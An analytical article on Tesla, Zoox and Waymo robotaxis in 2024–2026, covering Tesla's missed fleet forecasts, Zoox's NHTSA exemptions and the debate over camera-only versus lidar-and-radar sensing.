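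It was also unclear which cars would qualify. In October 2024 a Tesla executive told analysts that "All our vehicles today are Robotaxis", The Information reported. Musk later admitted that cars with older computers would need a major hardware upgrade to drive unsupervised. In July 2026 he said that upgrading them would make financial sense "at some point". *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla skipped a leading shareholder question about those upgrades on its October call, while promising unsupervised driving in customers' cars the next year.

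To expand in other ways, Tesla began seeking buyers for whole fleets of Cybercabs in September, while owners who had paid for FSD were still waiting for the income it had promised them (Dow, 2026, *Tesla opens search for Cybercab fleet sales*). In October Musk said Tesla would keep almost all Cybercabs in its own fleet (Mehrotra, 2026, *Tesla wants you to ride its Cybercab, not own one*). So Tesla will have to pay for most of its growth itself, at least until its income plan for owners begins.

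### The record of Tesla's forecasts

Tesla had promised a large robotaxi fleet many times before 2026. The table compares its main forecasts with what happened.

| Forecast | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A million robotaxis by 2020 | April 2019 | None by 2020; the first service opened in June 2025 |
| Unsupervised driving in Austin by June 2025, with other cities soon after | January 2025 | Service opened that month with safety monitors; driverless rides began in January 2026 and reached other cities in April |
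| 1,000 cars within a few months of the Austin launch | May 2025 | 42 driverless cars in Texas in late May 2026 |
| Autonomous rides for half the US population by the end of 2025 | July 2025 | Only Austin, with safety monitors |
| A fleet that doubles every month | January 2026 | About 620 cars in late May, against a forecast of 8,000 |
| Seven new cities in the first half of 2026 | January 2026 | Two by the end of June and five by 21 July |
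| Driverless cars in a quarter to half of the US, or dozens of major cities, by the end of 2026 | January 2026 | Eight metropolitan areas by early December |

Tesla came closest to meeting its forecasts when it predicted a specific step. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla planned to have unsupervised driving in Austin by June 2025, but Tesla missed that date by seven months. Bloomberg's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Drivers Start in Austin* (2026) reported that Musk then said repeatedly that driverless rides would begin before the end of 2025. Tesla missed that date by three weeks.

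Musk's forecasts of scale were much worse. In July 2025 he expected Tesla's robotaxis to reach "about half the population of the US" by December, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk’s Outlandish Vision* (2026). The Austin area has less than 1 percent of the country's population.

On Tesla's January earnings call, Musk said the fleet had over 500 vehicles and then forecast that it would double every month, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*. At that rate, a fleet of 500 in late January would have reached 8,000 by late May. Tesla actually had 42 driverless cars in Texas in late May and roughly 580 cars with drivers in the Bay Area, plus any monitored cars still working in Austin. The total had grown by perhaps a quarter in four months.

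Most of the original 500 cars had safety drivers, so even doubling on schedule would not have produced 8,000 driverless cars. The driverless fleet alone did grow as fast as Musk forecast, though doubling is much easier from one car than from 500. It went from one car on 22 January to 42 on 28 May, more than five doublings in just over four months.

Regulation can explain some of Tesla's missed targets. Musk made his forecast for the end of 2026 conditional on regulators' approval, and Tesla had not sought the permits it needed to run driverless taxis in California. But regulation does not explain why Tesla had so few cars in Texas, where the state's authorization rules did not take effect until 28 May 2026.

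Analysts disagreed about how much this record mattered. Dan Ives of Wedbush, an investment firm, took two rides at the Austin launch in June 2025 and wrote that "this is the future". Ronald Jewsikow of Guggenheim called the launch "baby steps", and Dan Levy of Barclays warned against being too optimistic about how fast Tesla could grow. When driverless rides began in January 2026, Deutsche Bank's analysts described the rollout as "clearly tracking behind schedule".

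That same month, Morningstar's *Tesla Earnings* (2026) raised its fair value estimate for a Tesla share from $300 to $400, partly because it valued robotaxis more highly. Morningstar took the first driverless rides and the plan for seven more cities as signs that the software was progressing well. This was thin evidence, since Tesla had removed the monitors from only a few cars and would open just two of the seven cities on time. But Morningstar and Deutsche Bank could both still be right, because Morningstar was valuing Tesla's profits over many years and Deutsche Bank was judging its schedule.

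### Tesla's expansion in 2026

Tesla's supporters can fairly reply that late is not never. The company opened driverless service in seven new metropolitan areas between April and November.

| Metropolitan area | Driverless rides began | In the plan for the first half of 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 22 January | Already open, with monitors |
| Dallas | 18 April | Yes |
| Houston | 18 April | Yes |
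| Miami | 3 July | Yes |
| Orlando | 21 July | Yes |
| Tampa | 21 July | Yes |
| Fort Worth | 2 November | No |
| San Antonio | 9 November | No |
| Phoenix | Not open by early December | Yes |
| Las Vegas | Not open by early December | Yes |

The three Florida launches missed their deadline by three weeks at most, a minor delay for a new kind of transport. Tesla moved faster in San Antonio. CultureMap San Antonio's *Tesla eyes San Antonio for Cybercab launch as robotaxi race heats up* (2026) reported on 28 October that Tesla had named the city as a future market, along with Las Vegas, Phoenix and Jacksonville, and rides began in San Antonio 12 days later. Tesla must have started preparing before the announcement, so this does not show how long a full launch takes.

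Tesla's launches did not clearly speed up, either. It opened no new area between 21 July and 2 November, right after Elluswamy predicted that launch times would shrink towards zero. Tesla may have preferred to add cars where it already operated, as the Wells Fargo analyst had suggested.

Driverless mileage grew much faster than the number of cities. The total rose from 380,000 miles in late July to nearly two million at the end of September, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, a Tencent News article on Tesla's results (苏, 2026). That is about 18 percent a week, or a doubling roughly every four weeks. Musk had forecast that the number of cars would double monthly, and mileage reached that rate about half a year later than he had forecast for cars.

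On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari noted that Tesla did not make clear whether the total included supervised miles. If driverless mileage had kept growing at 18 percent a week, it would have reached just under nine million by then, so most of the 10 million could well have been driverless.

Kothari pointed out that Waymo had needed ten years to reach its first 10 million autonomous miles. Tesla announced the same total less than 18 months after its service opened. The comparison exaggerates Tesla's relative speed, because Waymo spent most of those ten years on research, before the advances in AI that Dolgov considered essential. Tesla had also been developing driver assistance for about a decade before its first robotaxi ride. By 2026, Waymo's fleet was covering 10 million miles about every two and a half weeks.

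## Zoox's case for a vehicle with no driver's controls

Tesla hoped to overtake Waymo with cars it already built in huge numbers, while Zoox designed a new vehicle that no human would drive. In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), a letter to the federal road safety regulator, Zoox said it was developing the vehicle, driving software and taxi service together, for shared rides in cities. On this view, a converted passenger car is the wrong starting point because much of its layout serves a driver who is no longer there.

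### The vehicle

Zoox's vehicle is electric and carries four people in two rows that face each other. It is symmetrical and can drive equally well in either direction. Its top speed is 75 miles per hour, according to Roy (2026) in *Exclusive-Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*.

Zoox's vehicle can drive in either direction, so it can leave a dead end or a hotel entrance without turning round. This is useful for a taxi, which makes frequent kerbside stops. But each end needs both headlights and tail lights, and people on the street cannot tell from the vehicle's shape which way it will move off. The gain is probably modest, since Waymo's cars can turn round.

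Taking out the dashboard and driver's seat leaves room for a small cabin where four people can talk face to face. But two of the seats always face backwards, which makes some people feel sick, and a group of five needs a second vehicle. Tesla instead gave its Cybercab two seats, which suits people who travel alone or in pairs.

Because Zoox's vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, passengers cannot interfere with the driving, and Zoox does not pay for parts that nobody uses. However, nobody inside can drive a stuck vehicle out of the way, so Zoox has to keep staff ready to go to any vehicle and move it. Zoox also cannot put a safety driver in the vehicle while its software is still being developed, which Waymo did for years. Tesla avoided this problem by using Cybercabs that have steering wheels and pedals.

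Zoox also argued that keeping every vehicle under its own control would let it fix safety problems quickly. That is a good reason to own a fleet, but it has little to do with the vehicle's design, since Waymo can also update or withdraw its converted cars.

### Standards written for drivers

The design's largest drawback was legal. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and each manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles meet all that apply. American carmakers do not need government approval before they sell a new model, but NHTSA can check compliance afterwards.

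Many of the standards assume that someone is driving. The brake standard, for example, requires a brake pedal. Waymo avoided this obstacle by using cars that still had their controls. Most robotaxis on American roads meet every federal standard and need no exemption, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

Zoox first tried to do without an exemption too. It certified its vehicle on 30 June 2022, and its chief safety innovation officer, Mark Rosekind, called this "a historic milestone", as quoted in CarScoops' *Amazon's Zoox Faces Inquiry Over Autonomous Vehicle Certification For Public Roads*. Zoox thought it was reasonable to read the standards as not requiring driver's equipment in a driverless vehicle. It pointed out that NHTSA had accepted that such a vehicle did not need a driver's seat or certain manual controls.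 NHTSA held that the vehicle still needed other hand and foot controls, as well as windshield wipers and mirrors.

In September 2022 NHTSA ordered Zoox to explain its certification. On 3 March 2023 the agency opened a formal inquiry, called an audit query, into whether Zoox had relied on test procedures it had invented, or had decided for itself that some standards did not apply (NHTSA, 2023). Investigators later inspected two vehicles, and in December 2024 they reported multiple apparent violations of the standards.

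In its closing summary of the inquiry, NHTSA (2025) called Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for certifying its vehicle when it could have sought an exemption. This is a little harsh, because neither kind of exemption was an attractive option in 2022:

- A general exemption allows commercial use, but it could take years. General Motors and Ford both withdrew proposals for vehicles without controls after long delays, according to EVMagz. NHTSA later admitted that its traditional process was "inadequate" for deciding such applications in good time, in NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).
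- A special exemption, for purposes such as research and demonstrations, was quicker. But until April 2025 NHTSA gave these only to imported vehicles, and Zoox built its vehicles in the United States.

### The two exemptions

Once NHTSA opened the quicker exemption route to American-built vehicles, Zoox stopped defending its certification and applied for a demonstration exemption on 5 June 2025. NHTSA granted it on 4 August and closed its inquiry the same day. Zoox had to remove or cover any statement that its vehicles met all the federal standards.

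Zoox applied for a general exemption on 22 August 2025, less than three weeks later. NHTSA granted it on 30 July 2026.

| | Demonstration exemption | Commercial exemption |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 4 August 2025 to 4 August 2026 | 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 |
| Fares | Forbidden | Allowed, with state and local approval |
| Vehicles | Only those on a list; at first, no more than 50 operating at once | Up to 2,500 a year |
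| Places | Listed routes and areas in Foster City, San Francisco and the county around Las Vegas | Set by authorizations that NHTSA can widen or narrow |
| Bad weather | No driving | No driving |

The demonstration exemption kept Zoox's rides free in February 2026. In its permission letter, NHTSA (2025) barred Zoox from carrying people "in exchange for revenue-generating fares". Zoox had already promised in its request to take no revenue from fares, though it argued in a footnote that the law did not expressly forbid commercial activity under such an exemption. Zoox would also have needed state approval to charge in California, so its San Francisco rides might have stayed free even without the federal restriction.

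NHTSA's limit of 50 vehicles was temporary. It would end once Zoox had reported on one full month of operation, supplied performance data for August and met with NHTSA to discuss the results. Zoox could have done all this by the autumn of 2025, so the limit may not be the reason it had a fleet of 50 in early 2026.

A second condition, which could have lasted longer, limited the exemption to the vehicles on NHTSA's list, and Zoox needed separate permission to add more. NHTSA kept the list confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many vehicles Zoox was allowed to run that winter. The inquiry had covered 64 vehicles, and Zoox had taken some of those off the road.

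NHTSA also limited the vehicles to roads with speed limits of up to 45 miles per hour around Las Vegas and 25 in San Francisco, which ruled out freeways. The vehicles had to stop for heavy rain, heavy fog or winds above 25 miles per hour. Zoox had to ask NHTSA before changing its routes and allow at least 45 days for an answer.

The commercial exemption took 11 months. NHTSA asked for public comments more than six months in, in March 2026, through the Federal Register notice *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026). Part of the delay came from NHTSA's questions about the vehicle, its software and its operations, which Zoox answered in January.

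The exemption covers parts of eight standards: defrosters, wipers, lights, rear visibility, brakes, window glass, interior impacts and crash protection. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* describes the agency's planned changes to the last two standards as concerning sun visors and warning labels. Zoox's exemption from them probably concerns similar details, rather than seat belts or airbags.

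NHTSA (2026) granted the exemption because it found that the standards would otherwise keep Zoox from deploying a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that met them all. This judgment was mainly about the vehicle, and Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, said the agency still wanted to make sure the driving software would work properly (Carrier Management, 2026). No federal standard yet set a level of performance for such software, so before a launch NHTSA had more say over whether Zoox could leave out wipers than over how well any company's robotaxis drove.

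NHTSA kept a good deal of control after the launch. Zoox must have trained remote assistants available at all times and send monthly reports. It must also be able to halt every vehicle if NHTSA finds an imminent danger, according to *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* by the law firm Baker Donelson.

On the same day, NHTSA also made existing vehicles eligible for general exemptions, a less noticed change that may have mattered just as much to Zoox. The old rule appeared to allow these exemptions only for vehicles built after NHTSA had granted one. Without the change, Zoox would probably have had to build a new fleet before it could charge riders, and its permission to run its existing fleet was due to expire within days.

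### From free rides to fares

Zoox opened in Las Vegas a month after it received the demonstration exemption, and in San Francisco two months later. In Las Vegas it picked people up at fixed stops. Fortune (2026) reported that on the afternoon of the commercial approval, at least a couple of people were waiting for rides along the Strip at most of the stops.

By then Zoox had carried more than 500,000 passengers and had another 500,000 people on its waitlist, according to company figures published by IAA Mobility, a German trade fair. The waitlist shows that people were curious about Zoox, but not that they would choose it over a Waymo or an Uber at the same price.

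The passenger total also suggests that the service had stopped growing. Zoox averaged about 11,000 passengers a week since the launch, slightly below the 12,000 it had averaged by spring. Both totals are round numbers, so the small drop may not be real, but rapid growth would have raised the average.

Zoox began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August 2026, within weeks of the federal decision. It added the city's airport in September, so riders could use the service for more than short trips between hotels. In November its vehicles became available through Uber's app, which let Zoox reach customers who had never downloaded its own. Zoox had told NHTSA in 2025 that it eventually wanted to expand its demonstration to Austin and Miami.

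### Tesla's Cybercab

Tesla faced the same obstacle with the Cybercab and, as Zoox had done in 2022, certified that its vehicle met every applicable standard. Tesla began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. Gear Live (2026) reports that the company never applied for an exemption.

NHTSA opened an audit query that day, covering an estimated 1,000 Cybercabs. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), it would consider how far Tesla had relied on deciding that certain standards did not apply. The agency had asked Zoox almost the same question three and a half years earlier.

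Outsiders cannot yet judge whether Tesla has a better answer than Zoox did. NHTSA sent the company 21 questions, but the public version of Tesla's reply contains no information, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026). NHTSA's inspectors rejected a similar legal argument from Zoox, which is a bad sign for Tesla's. The Cybercab is a different vehicle, though, and Tesla may have met some of the standards in ways that Zoox did not.

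Tesla's choice looks stronger as a business decision, because an audit query does not stop a company from operating. Zoox kept its vehicles on public roads throughout its 29-month query. If Tesla's takes as long, it will end in early 2029. In the meantime, Tesla can charge fares without the limit of 2,500 vehicles a year that comes with an exemption. Zoox had to wait four years from its own certification to its first fare.

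The rules may also change in Tesla's favour. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) describes regulators as racing to rewrite the old standards. NHTSA was revising all eight standards that had held up Zoox, and expected that vehicles without controls might eventually need no individual exemptions. But Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) notes that the existing standards apply until the revisions are finished. The new standards would not necessarily excuse Cybercabs Tesla had already built.

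Tesla also had less to lose from an adverse NHTSA ruling. If the agency forced the Cybercab off the road, Tesla could still run Model Ys. Zoox had only one vehicle to offer the public, so a similar ruling could have shut down its whole service.

### How much regulation held Zoox back

Zoox charged no fares in Las Vegas in February 2026 solely because federal rules prohibited it. If all 500,000 passengers up to July had paid $10 each, Zoox would have taken in $5 million, a trivial sum for Amazon. The ban probably hurt Zoox more by keeping it from learning how many people would pay, and how much.

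Waymo gave more rides than Zoox almost entirely because it had more vehicles. Zoox carried 12,000 passengers a week in about 50 vehicles, or roughly 240 people per vehicle. If two people shared a typical ride, each Zoox vehicle gave about 120 rides a week, compared with about 133 for each Waymo car. Free rides helped to keep Zoox's vehicles busy, but the company did not lack passengers. At 120 rides per vehicle, it would have needed more than 3,000 vehicles to match Waymo.

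Regulation only partly explains why Zoox had so few vehicles. The inquiry gave the company a good reason not to build hundreds of vehicles that NHTSA might ban, and after August 2025 it needed permission for each one it added. But Korosec (2025) reported in *Federal regulators give Zoox an exemption for its custom-built robotaxis* that the inquiry had not slowed Zoox's development and testing. The federal dispute also cannot explain the 20-month gap between Waymo opening its driverless service in Phoenix to everyone and Zoox certifying its vehicle.

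Zoox's service areas were small mostly because of its own choices. NHTSA approved a demonstration in the three places where Zoox was already operating, and Zoox had described Austin and Miami only as later additions. A faster decision on fares would not have enlarged the service areas, and even if it had let Zoox run 200 vehicles by February, Waymo would still have had 15 times as many.

Zoox also caused much of its own regulatory trouble by choosing this design. It could have started a service with converted cars, as Waymo did, and introduced its own vehicle once the rules allowed, but it would have given up its main difference from Waymo for at least a few years. Since July 2026, federal limits on vehicle numbers have been much less of an excuse, because Zoox may now add up to 50 times its February fleet every year.

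## Cameras alone or cameras with lidar and radar

The most visible difference between the three services was in their cars' sensors. Waymo and Zoox combined cameras with lidar and radar, while Tesla relied on cameras. Waymo's engineers think relying on cameras limits how safe a car can become without a human driver. Tesla's engineers think better software can solve the problem, and that extra sensors add cost and confusion.

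### What each sensor measures

A camera records colour and brightness. It captures fine detail, and it is the only one of the three sensors that can read a painted sign or tell a red light from a green one. But a single picture does not record distance. A 1.7-metre adult 100 metres away looks as tall as a 1.2-metre child about 70 metres away. Software has to work out the distance from other clues, such as how things move between frames. A camera also depends on outside light, so it works poorly in the dark, and low sun can wash out part of the picture.

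Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. A pulse that comes back after one microsecond has hit something 150 metres away. Many thousands of pulses form a three-dimensional picture called a point cloud. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness does not affect it, but it can miss fine detail at long range. For example, pulses that leave the sensor a tenth of a degree apart are about 17 centimetres apart at 100 metres, so they can miss a thin object between them. Fog, spray and dust also scatter some of the light. Waymo (2026) reports that it redesigned its newest lidar to see better through bad weather and heavy road spray, and to avoid distortion near highly reflective signs.

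Radar uses radio waves, which pass through fog, rain and snow much more easily than light does. It also measures speed directly using the Doppler effect, in which waves that bounce off an approaching object come back at a slightly higher frequency. Radar's picture is coarser than a camera's or lidar's, so it may show that something is coming but not what it is.

### The sensors on each car

Most of Waymo's lead in February 2026 came from Jaguars with its fifth-generation equipment. The sixth generation, which Waymo (2024) had described a year and a half earlier, was just starting driverless operation, with employees and their guests as passengers.

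| | Waymo, fifth generation | Waymo, sixth generation | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 29 | 13 | 8 |
| Lidars | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Radars | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 23 | 8 |

Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver* reports that Waymo cut its number of sensors by 42 percent. Of the 17 sensors it dropped, 16 were cameras. Waymo says a new 17-megapixel camera lets it cover the same surroundings with fewer cameras. Waymo therefore saved money without moving towards Tesla's camera-only approach, as the share of lidars and radars among its sensors rose from about a quarter to more than two-fifths.

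Tesla instead moved to cameras alone. It removed radar from its cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors, which detect nearby objects with sound, in 2022, according to Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026). Its Cybercab has eight cameras and no lidar or radar, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*.

Zoox uses cameras, lidar and radar, as Waymo does, and adds long-wave infrared cameras. Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI, lists all four in Zoox's sensor pods. The infrared cameras, supplied by FLIR, detect heat, so people and animals can stand out on a dark street.

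Zoox put an identical pod with a 270-degree view at each of the vehicle's four corners, according to Driving Vision News' *Zoox Details 360° Vision System for Robotaxis* (2026). The vehicle's body blocks the other 90 degrees. Both front pods cover the area straight ahead, and three pods cover the area diagonally off each corner. If one pod fails, every spot around the vehicle is still in view of at least one other.

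Zoox's pods have a range of 150 metres in all directions, which a vehicle covers in about seven and a half seconds at 45 miles per hour. Waymo says its sixth-generation equipment has a range of up to 500 metres, or about 17 seconds at 65 miles per hour. Zoox can manage with a shorter range because its vehicles drive mostly on slower city streets.

Zoox had at least as many kinds of sensor as Waymo but only about 50 vehicles. Lidar and radar may have helped Waymo get ahead, but they were not enough on their own to put a company in the lead.

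### How much a second sensor helps

Suppose a car's cameras miss an object once in every 10,000 encounters, and its lidar misses one once in every 1,000. If the misses are independent, a miss by the cameras makes a miss by the lidar no more likely, and the chance that both miss the same object is the product of the two:

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

With these invented numbers, adding a sensor ten times worse than the cameras cuts misses by a factor of 1,000. The car gains three nines of reliability without an improvement to either sensor, which is why engineers like to combine imperfect sensors.

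The trouble is that real misses often have shared causes. Thick dust can weaken both sensors at once, and so can mud thrown up by a lorry. If *c* is the share of the cameras' misses that have a cause which also blinds the lidar, the chance that both miss an object becomes roughly:

*c*/10,000 + (1 − *c*)/10,000,000

| Share of camera misses with a shared cause | How often both sensors miss |
|---|---|
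| None | Once in 10 million |
| 0.1 percent | Once in 5 million |
| 1 percent | Once in about 910,000 |
| 10 percent | Once in about 99,000 |
| All | Once in 10,000 |

Even a small overlap removes most of the benefit calculated by simple multiplication. If one camera miss in a hundred has a shared cause, the pair fails 11 times as often as that calculation predicts. But even with a 10 percent overlap, the two sensors together miss only a tenth as many objects as the cameras alone.

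The kind of sensor therefore matters more than the number. A second camera next to the first helps if a leaf covers one lens, but low sun will dazzle both. Adding radar helps more because it shares few of a camera's weaknesses.

Better sensing also doesn't correct bad decisions. Suppose the software mishandles one in every 100,000 objects that the sensors have detected properly. With cameras alone, the car would fail about 11 times in 100,000 encounters, ten times because it missed the object and once because it misjudged it. With lidar as well, it would fail about once. Lidar would therefore reduce failures by a factor of about 11, far less than 1,000, and almost all the remaining failures would be errors of judgment.

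### Tesla's argument against more sensors

According to Crypto News Navigator, Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy argued at a conference in January 2026 that cameras should be enough for a car because people navigate with their eyes, and that self-driving is a problem of AI, not sensors. If a human can drive through a busy city with two forward-facing eyes, visible light must carry the information needed to drive. Eight cameras can also look in every direction at once, and they do not get tired or drunk.

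Waymo's own gains from better software give this argument some support. Dolgov said in 2018 that deep neural networks had cut Waymo's errors in detecting pedestrians by a factor of 100 within months, according to Buteau's collection of Dolgov's remarks.

Elon Musk goes further and argues that adding lidar and radar makes a car more dangerous. In an August 2025 post quoted by Electrek (2025), he blamed "sensor contention" and asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He added that Tesla had turned off its radars to make its cars safer.

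He was describing a real design problem, because a car that combines two sensors badly can be less safe than a car with one. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an object, it will miss very little, but it will also brake for either sensor's false alarms, and sudden braking for nothing can cause a crash. If it brakes only when both do, false alarms become rare, but with the numbers above the car would ignore a real object 11 times in 10,000, which is 11 times as often as it would with cameras alone.

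But two of Tesla's eight cameras, or two frames from one camera, can also give conflicting information about the same object. Tesla expects its neural network to resolve those conflicts, so it needs another reason to think a network could not learn to resolve conflicts with lidar. Musk also wrote that Waymo's cars could not drive on highways because of sensor contention, but by the following February they were carrying passengers on freeways.

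Musk has reportedly not always opposed radar in principle. According to 凤凰网科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Electrek report, he once wrote in a private message that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but that no satisfactory radar was available. Tesla engineers had reportedly tried to persuade him to keep radar, but he overruled them.

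Tesla's last argument is about cost. Musk expects cameras to be more capable and less expensive, according to Stocktwits. Cost matters much more to Tesla than to Waymo because Tesla plans to use customers' cars. An extra $1,000 of sensors per car would cost $3 million for a fleet of 3,000, but $1 billion for a million cars. Fitting lidar only to robotaxis would be cheaper, but then customers would drive their billions of miles in cars with different sensors, and the data would be less useful for training.

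This business reason is probably stronger than the technical ones. It explains why Tesla would choose cameras even if lidar made a car somewhat safer, but it does not show that cameras are safe enough.

### Waymo's reply

Dolgov answered the argument about human sight in a talk at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, in the summer of 2026. He agreed that people drive with only their eyes, and said that cameras are a reasonable choice for a driver-assistance product or for roughly human performance. But he said that if a company wants a car to be much safer than a human driver, weak sensing gives it "a safety curve that flattens out way too early" (CleanTechnica, *Waymo CEO*, 2026).

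According to Electrek, Dolgov showed several cases in which the cameras were nearly useless but the lidar picture was clear. In one, lidar detected a pedestrian at the roadside during a dust storm in Phoenix. In others, people climbed over a concrete barrier onto a road at night, and children chased dogs across an unlit street. He also described a Waymo that caught a tree branch its wipers could not remove. The car used its other sensors to drive back to the depot.

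PodRocket's *Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov* describes a case in which the lidar detected a pedestrian hidden behind a city bus by picking up reflections off the person's feet.

These cases show that lidar sometimes detects what a camera cannot, but not how often. That frequency determines where the safety of a camera-only system levels off. That level could be quite high, because many human crashes come from drivers who could have seen the danger but were looking elsewhere. If poor visibility caused one serious crash in 20, a perfect driver with only cameras could still avoid the other 19.

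A car with only cameras can also slow down or pull over when it cannot see. This would reduce its working hours but keep it safe, provided that it detected the problem in time. A taxi company would still not want its fleet out of service in every dust storm. More sensors do not guarantee that a service can run in bad weather, either. Zoox had four kinds, and its federal exemptions still required it to stop operating in heavy rain and fog.

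Discussing conflicts between sensors, Dolgov said the different types are "not backups to each other". A separate part of the AI model, called an encoder, processes the data from each type, and the system then merges the results into one view of the world. The model can learn to rely on the camera for the colour of a traffic light and on the radar for the speed of a car in fog, so no sensor has to take priority in every conflict.

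Waymo sometimes describes its system differently. Its February announcement said that lidar and radar provide "the necessary redundancy" when a camera's view is limited, and Srikanth Thirumalai called them "an additional safety net" at a conference covered by Fortune (2025). Both descriptions can be true, because the sensors complement one another in clear weather and the system has to rely on the others when one is obstructed.

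Thirumalai also said that, in Waymo's own training, its models detected their surroundings far better with all three sensor types than with one or more removed, according to Axios. The result is believable but limited, because Waymo designed its system around all three, and such a system may do badly when it loses one. Tesla's system has used only cameras since 2021, and Tesla has far more camera data to train it on. A fairer test would be to train a separate system for each set of sensors, with the same effort and data, and count how many objects each missed in glare, darkness, fog and rain.

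On cost, Dolgov replied that sensor prices fall fast, so anyone who rejects lidar because of today's price is relying on a number with "a fairly short shelf life". Waymo reports that lidar and radar have become much cheaper, partly because carmakers now put lidar in ordinary cars. If prices keep falling, Tesla will save less and less by leaving these sensors out.

### Maps and driving software

Waymo's detailed maps have caused a similar dispute. Automotive Dive explains that a Waymo finds its exact position by matching its map against what its sensors detect. Satellite positioning alone can be wrong by several metres, enough to put a car in the wrong lane. The map also lets the car plan for things its sensors cannot detect yet, such as a stop sign behind a parked lorry.

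The map is in effect another sensor with different weaknesses. It still shows a stop sign hidden by fog, but it doesn't show roadworks that began this morning. When the map and the street disagree, the software has to decide which to rely on, so Waymo cannot avoid a version of Musk's question about sensors.

Tesla's cars use an ordinary street map to choose a route, and work out the lanes and signs as they drive. This should make it cheaper to start service in a new city and make roadworks less disruptive. But a Tesla gets no warning of a sign that its cameras cannot see.

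The two companies' driving software used to differ more than it does now. The traditional design divides the work into stages. One program identifies objects, another predicts where they will go, and a third chooses a path. Engineers can inspect each stage, but the later stages don't receive any information that the first one leaves out. An end-to-end system instead uses a single network trained to go from sensor data to driving. It can use details that engineers didn't think to pass on, but its mistakes are harder to trace.

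Tesla's system is end-to-end, turning pixels directly into driving controls. Waymo moved in the same direction when it replaced its many small models with one large driving model.

Waymo still keeps some of the older structure. Along with a path for the car, its model produces readable descriptions of the scene, which engineers call structured intermediate representations. Other software can check the path against these descriptions while the car is moving, and could reject one that runs through a pedestrian. Dolgov cautioned that this adds layers of checking but does not guarantee that every decision is safe, according to Buteau.

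Asterisk describes Tesla's network as identifying objects and estimating their size before it plans a path, so it differs from Waymo's only in degree. Since both companies now rely on large learned models, the general design of their software probably explains little of Waymo's lead. The companies differ more clearly in their sensors, maps and extra checks.

### Tesla's system in poor visibility

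The best public evidence about the limits of Tesla's cameras comes from a federal inquiry into FSD (Supervised), the version in customers' cars. NHTSA opened the inquiry on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. The agency later identified nine such crashes, including one that killed a person and another that caused an injury.

NHTSA examined whether Tesla's FSD could detect when its cameras' visibility was degraded and warn the driver in time. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD either failed to detect common problems such as glare and airborne dust or gave no alert until immediately before impact, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

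To fix the problem, Tesla started work on an update to its warning system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In April 2025 the company announced another improvement, "direct photon counting", in which the software uses the camera's raw light readings instead of a finished picture. Tesla said this eliminated the effect of glare. It may well help with glare, but it cannot recover light that dust or fog has blocked.

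On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, the stage before it closes a case or seeks a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million cars, and the agency added six recent incidents for review.

In July NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It requested everything related to a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of vision-only driving. The title suggests that somebody at Tesla thought radar was useful. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the document describes a general weakness in vision-only driving or a few unusual cases.

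NHTSA also asked Tesla how far away its system can detect objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. If NHTSA publishes the answer, it would be more useful than either company's speeches. The agency also asked why Tesla changed an alert about degraded vision from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime.

NHTSA also asked Tesla to justify its public claims, including a post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Tesla's manual is more cautious, telling owners in *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings* that dirty cameras and rain can affect performance, and that self-driving features may be unavailable if something blocks or blinds a camera. NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to complete its answers to eight of the questions, including those on "Radar Saves Us" and photon counting, according to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026).

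Nine crashes is a very small number given the billions of miles that customers have driven with FSD. But the true number could be higher, because Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data had kept it from identifying crashes consistently. Drivers must also have avoided some crashes by taking over. And the inquiry has no comparison group of similar cars with lidar or radar, so it cannot show how many of the nine crashes those sensors would have prevented.

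The findings apply only partly to Tesla's robotaxis, which may have newer software and can stay off the road in bad weather. But the problem is in one way more serious for them, because a driverless car can't warn a person to take the wheel when it cannot see, as a customer's car can. It has to detect the problem itself and still see well enough to stop somewhere safe.

### Evidence from driverless cars

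During 2026, Tesla ran driverless cars with cameras alone in several metropolitan areas. This refuted the strongest claim against the company, that a car needs lidar to carry passengers without a driver.

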